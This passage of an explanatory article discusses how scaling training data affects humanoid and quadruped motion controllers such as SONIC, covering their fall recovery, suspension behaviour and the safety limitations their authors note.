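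On 7,016 clips of kinds of movement absent from training, the smallest network completed 98.0 percent and the largest 99.6 percent, so failures fell from about 140 to 28. More data and more computing also improved the results. On the physical G1, the controller completed 123 of 124 movements.

Broad training also helped at speeds where a specialist controller often failed. In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller designed for walking, at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres a second. SONIC stayed up in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. OpenHomie failed much more often above about 2 metres a second. Luo and colleagues attribute SONIC's better result to its diverse training data, though the two controllers also differ in size and design.

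The new movements in these tests are new in content, such as a style of dance the network hadn't practised, but the robot still performs them on a floor. Motion capture records how a body moves but doesn't directly record what supports it. When preparing the data, the researchers removed movements the robot could not physically perform, including stair climbing and sitting, presumably because the simulator had no stairs or chairs. This is sensible for training a motion tracker, but it removes some of the recordings in which something other than a flat floor supports the body.

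*Behavior Foundations for Quadruped Robots* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) reports a similar scaling effect in four-legged robots. As the researchers added training clips, their controller copied unfamiliar movements better, and the gap between its performance on familiar and unfamiliar movements narrowed. Their library holds 16,074 clips, about 22 hours of movement. They ran the clips generated from artificial video through a simulator and discarded any in which the robot fell, drifted off or reached runaway speeds. So a larger library of this kind mainly adds movements that a robot can complete.

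The controller learns from more than the clips, because reinforcement learning also explores the states around each movement. SONIC's simulator pushes the robot at intervals and adds errors to the motion commands. Zhao and colleagues ran their trained controller in simulation and had specialist policies supply the right action for each state it reached, including states the specialists would have avoided. But their system also includes separate mechanisms for recovery and safety, which suggests they don't expect scale alone to cover every case.

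Several other groups in 2026 put more emphasis on the kind of training than on the amount. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) cites the cost of SONIC's 700-hour collection and instead trains the policy in a wider range of states to make it more robust to disturbances. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* favours fast adaptation to changing conditions over a larger network.

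Chen and colleagues go further and describe large motion-trained controllers as "vulnerable to environmental shifts". In simulation, their system beat others, including one that combined SONIC with a text-driven planner. This is weaker evidence against scaling than it sounds, because the comparison mostly tests the planner, and their own system also uses a large motion-trained controller.

Broader practice should help a fallen robot sooner than a hanging one. SONIC can already make the G1 kneel, crawl and get up, so its training covers some postures that early termination excludes from ordinary training. *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (October 2026) presents a single controller that stands up after a fall, tries again if uneven ground makes its first attempt fail, and recovers from a stuck knee or a slip off a rung. The controller follows a plan of which body parts should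 touch what. In the tests, it succeeded at least 98.5 percent of the time in every category of movement using contact plans alone. Because such a controller practises using its hands and body as supports, losing a foothold takes it less far outside its training than it would take a walking policy. Getting up more reliably would not make the robot safer for a person beside it, though, unless the reward also covered people.

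A small amount of practice hanging from a hoist may help the controller there more than a great deal of ordinary practice. Langosco and colleagues found that training on thousands of varied CoinRun levels did not teach the character to seek the coin, but that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the levels helped a lot. With 4,096 simulated robots, 2 percent would be about 82 hanging from ropes. The share needed for hanging could be quite different, because the CoinRun result concerns a wrong goal rather than a lost skill.

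Nobody appears to have published a suspension test of a controller as large as SONIC. NVIDIA's simulator instructions have users start the policy before the robot drops to the ground, which hints that the robot doesn't regularly thrash at that point. But a simulator can hold a robot more steadily than a rope does, and the wait before the drop may last only seconds. On the same page, NVIDIA tells users of the real G1 to clear a safety zone and keep someone ready to trigger the emergency stop. Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety as a limitation and warn that the robot may lose its balance in more extreme conditions.
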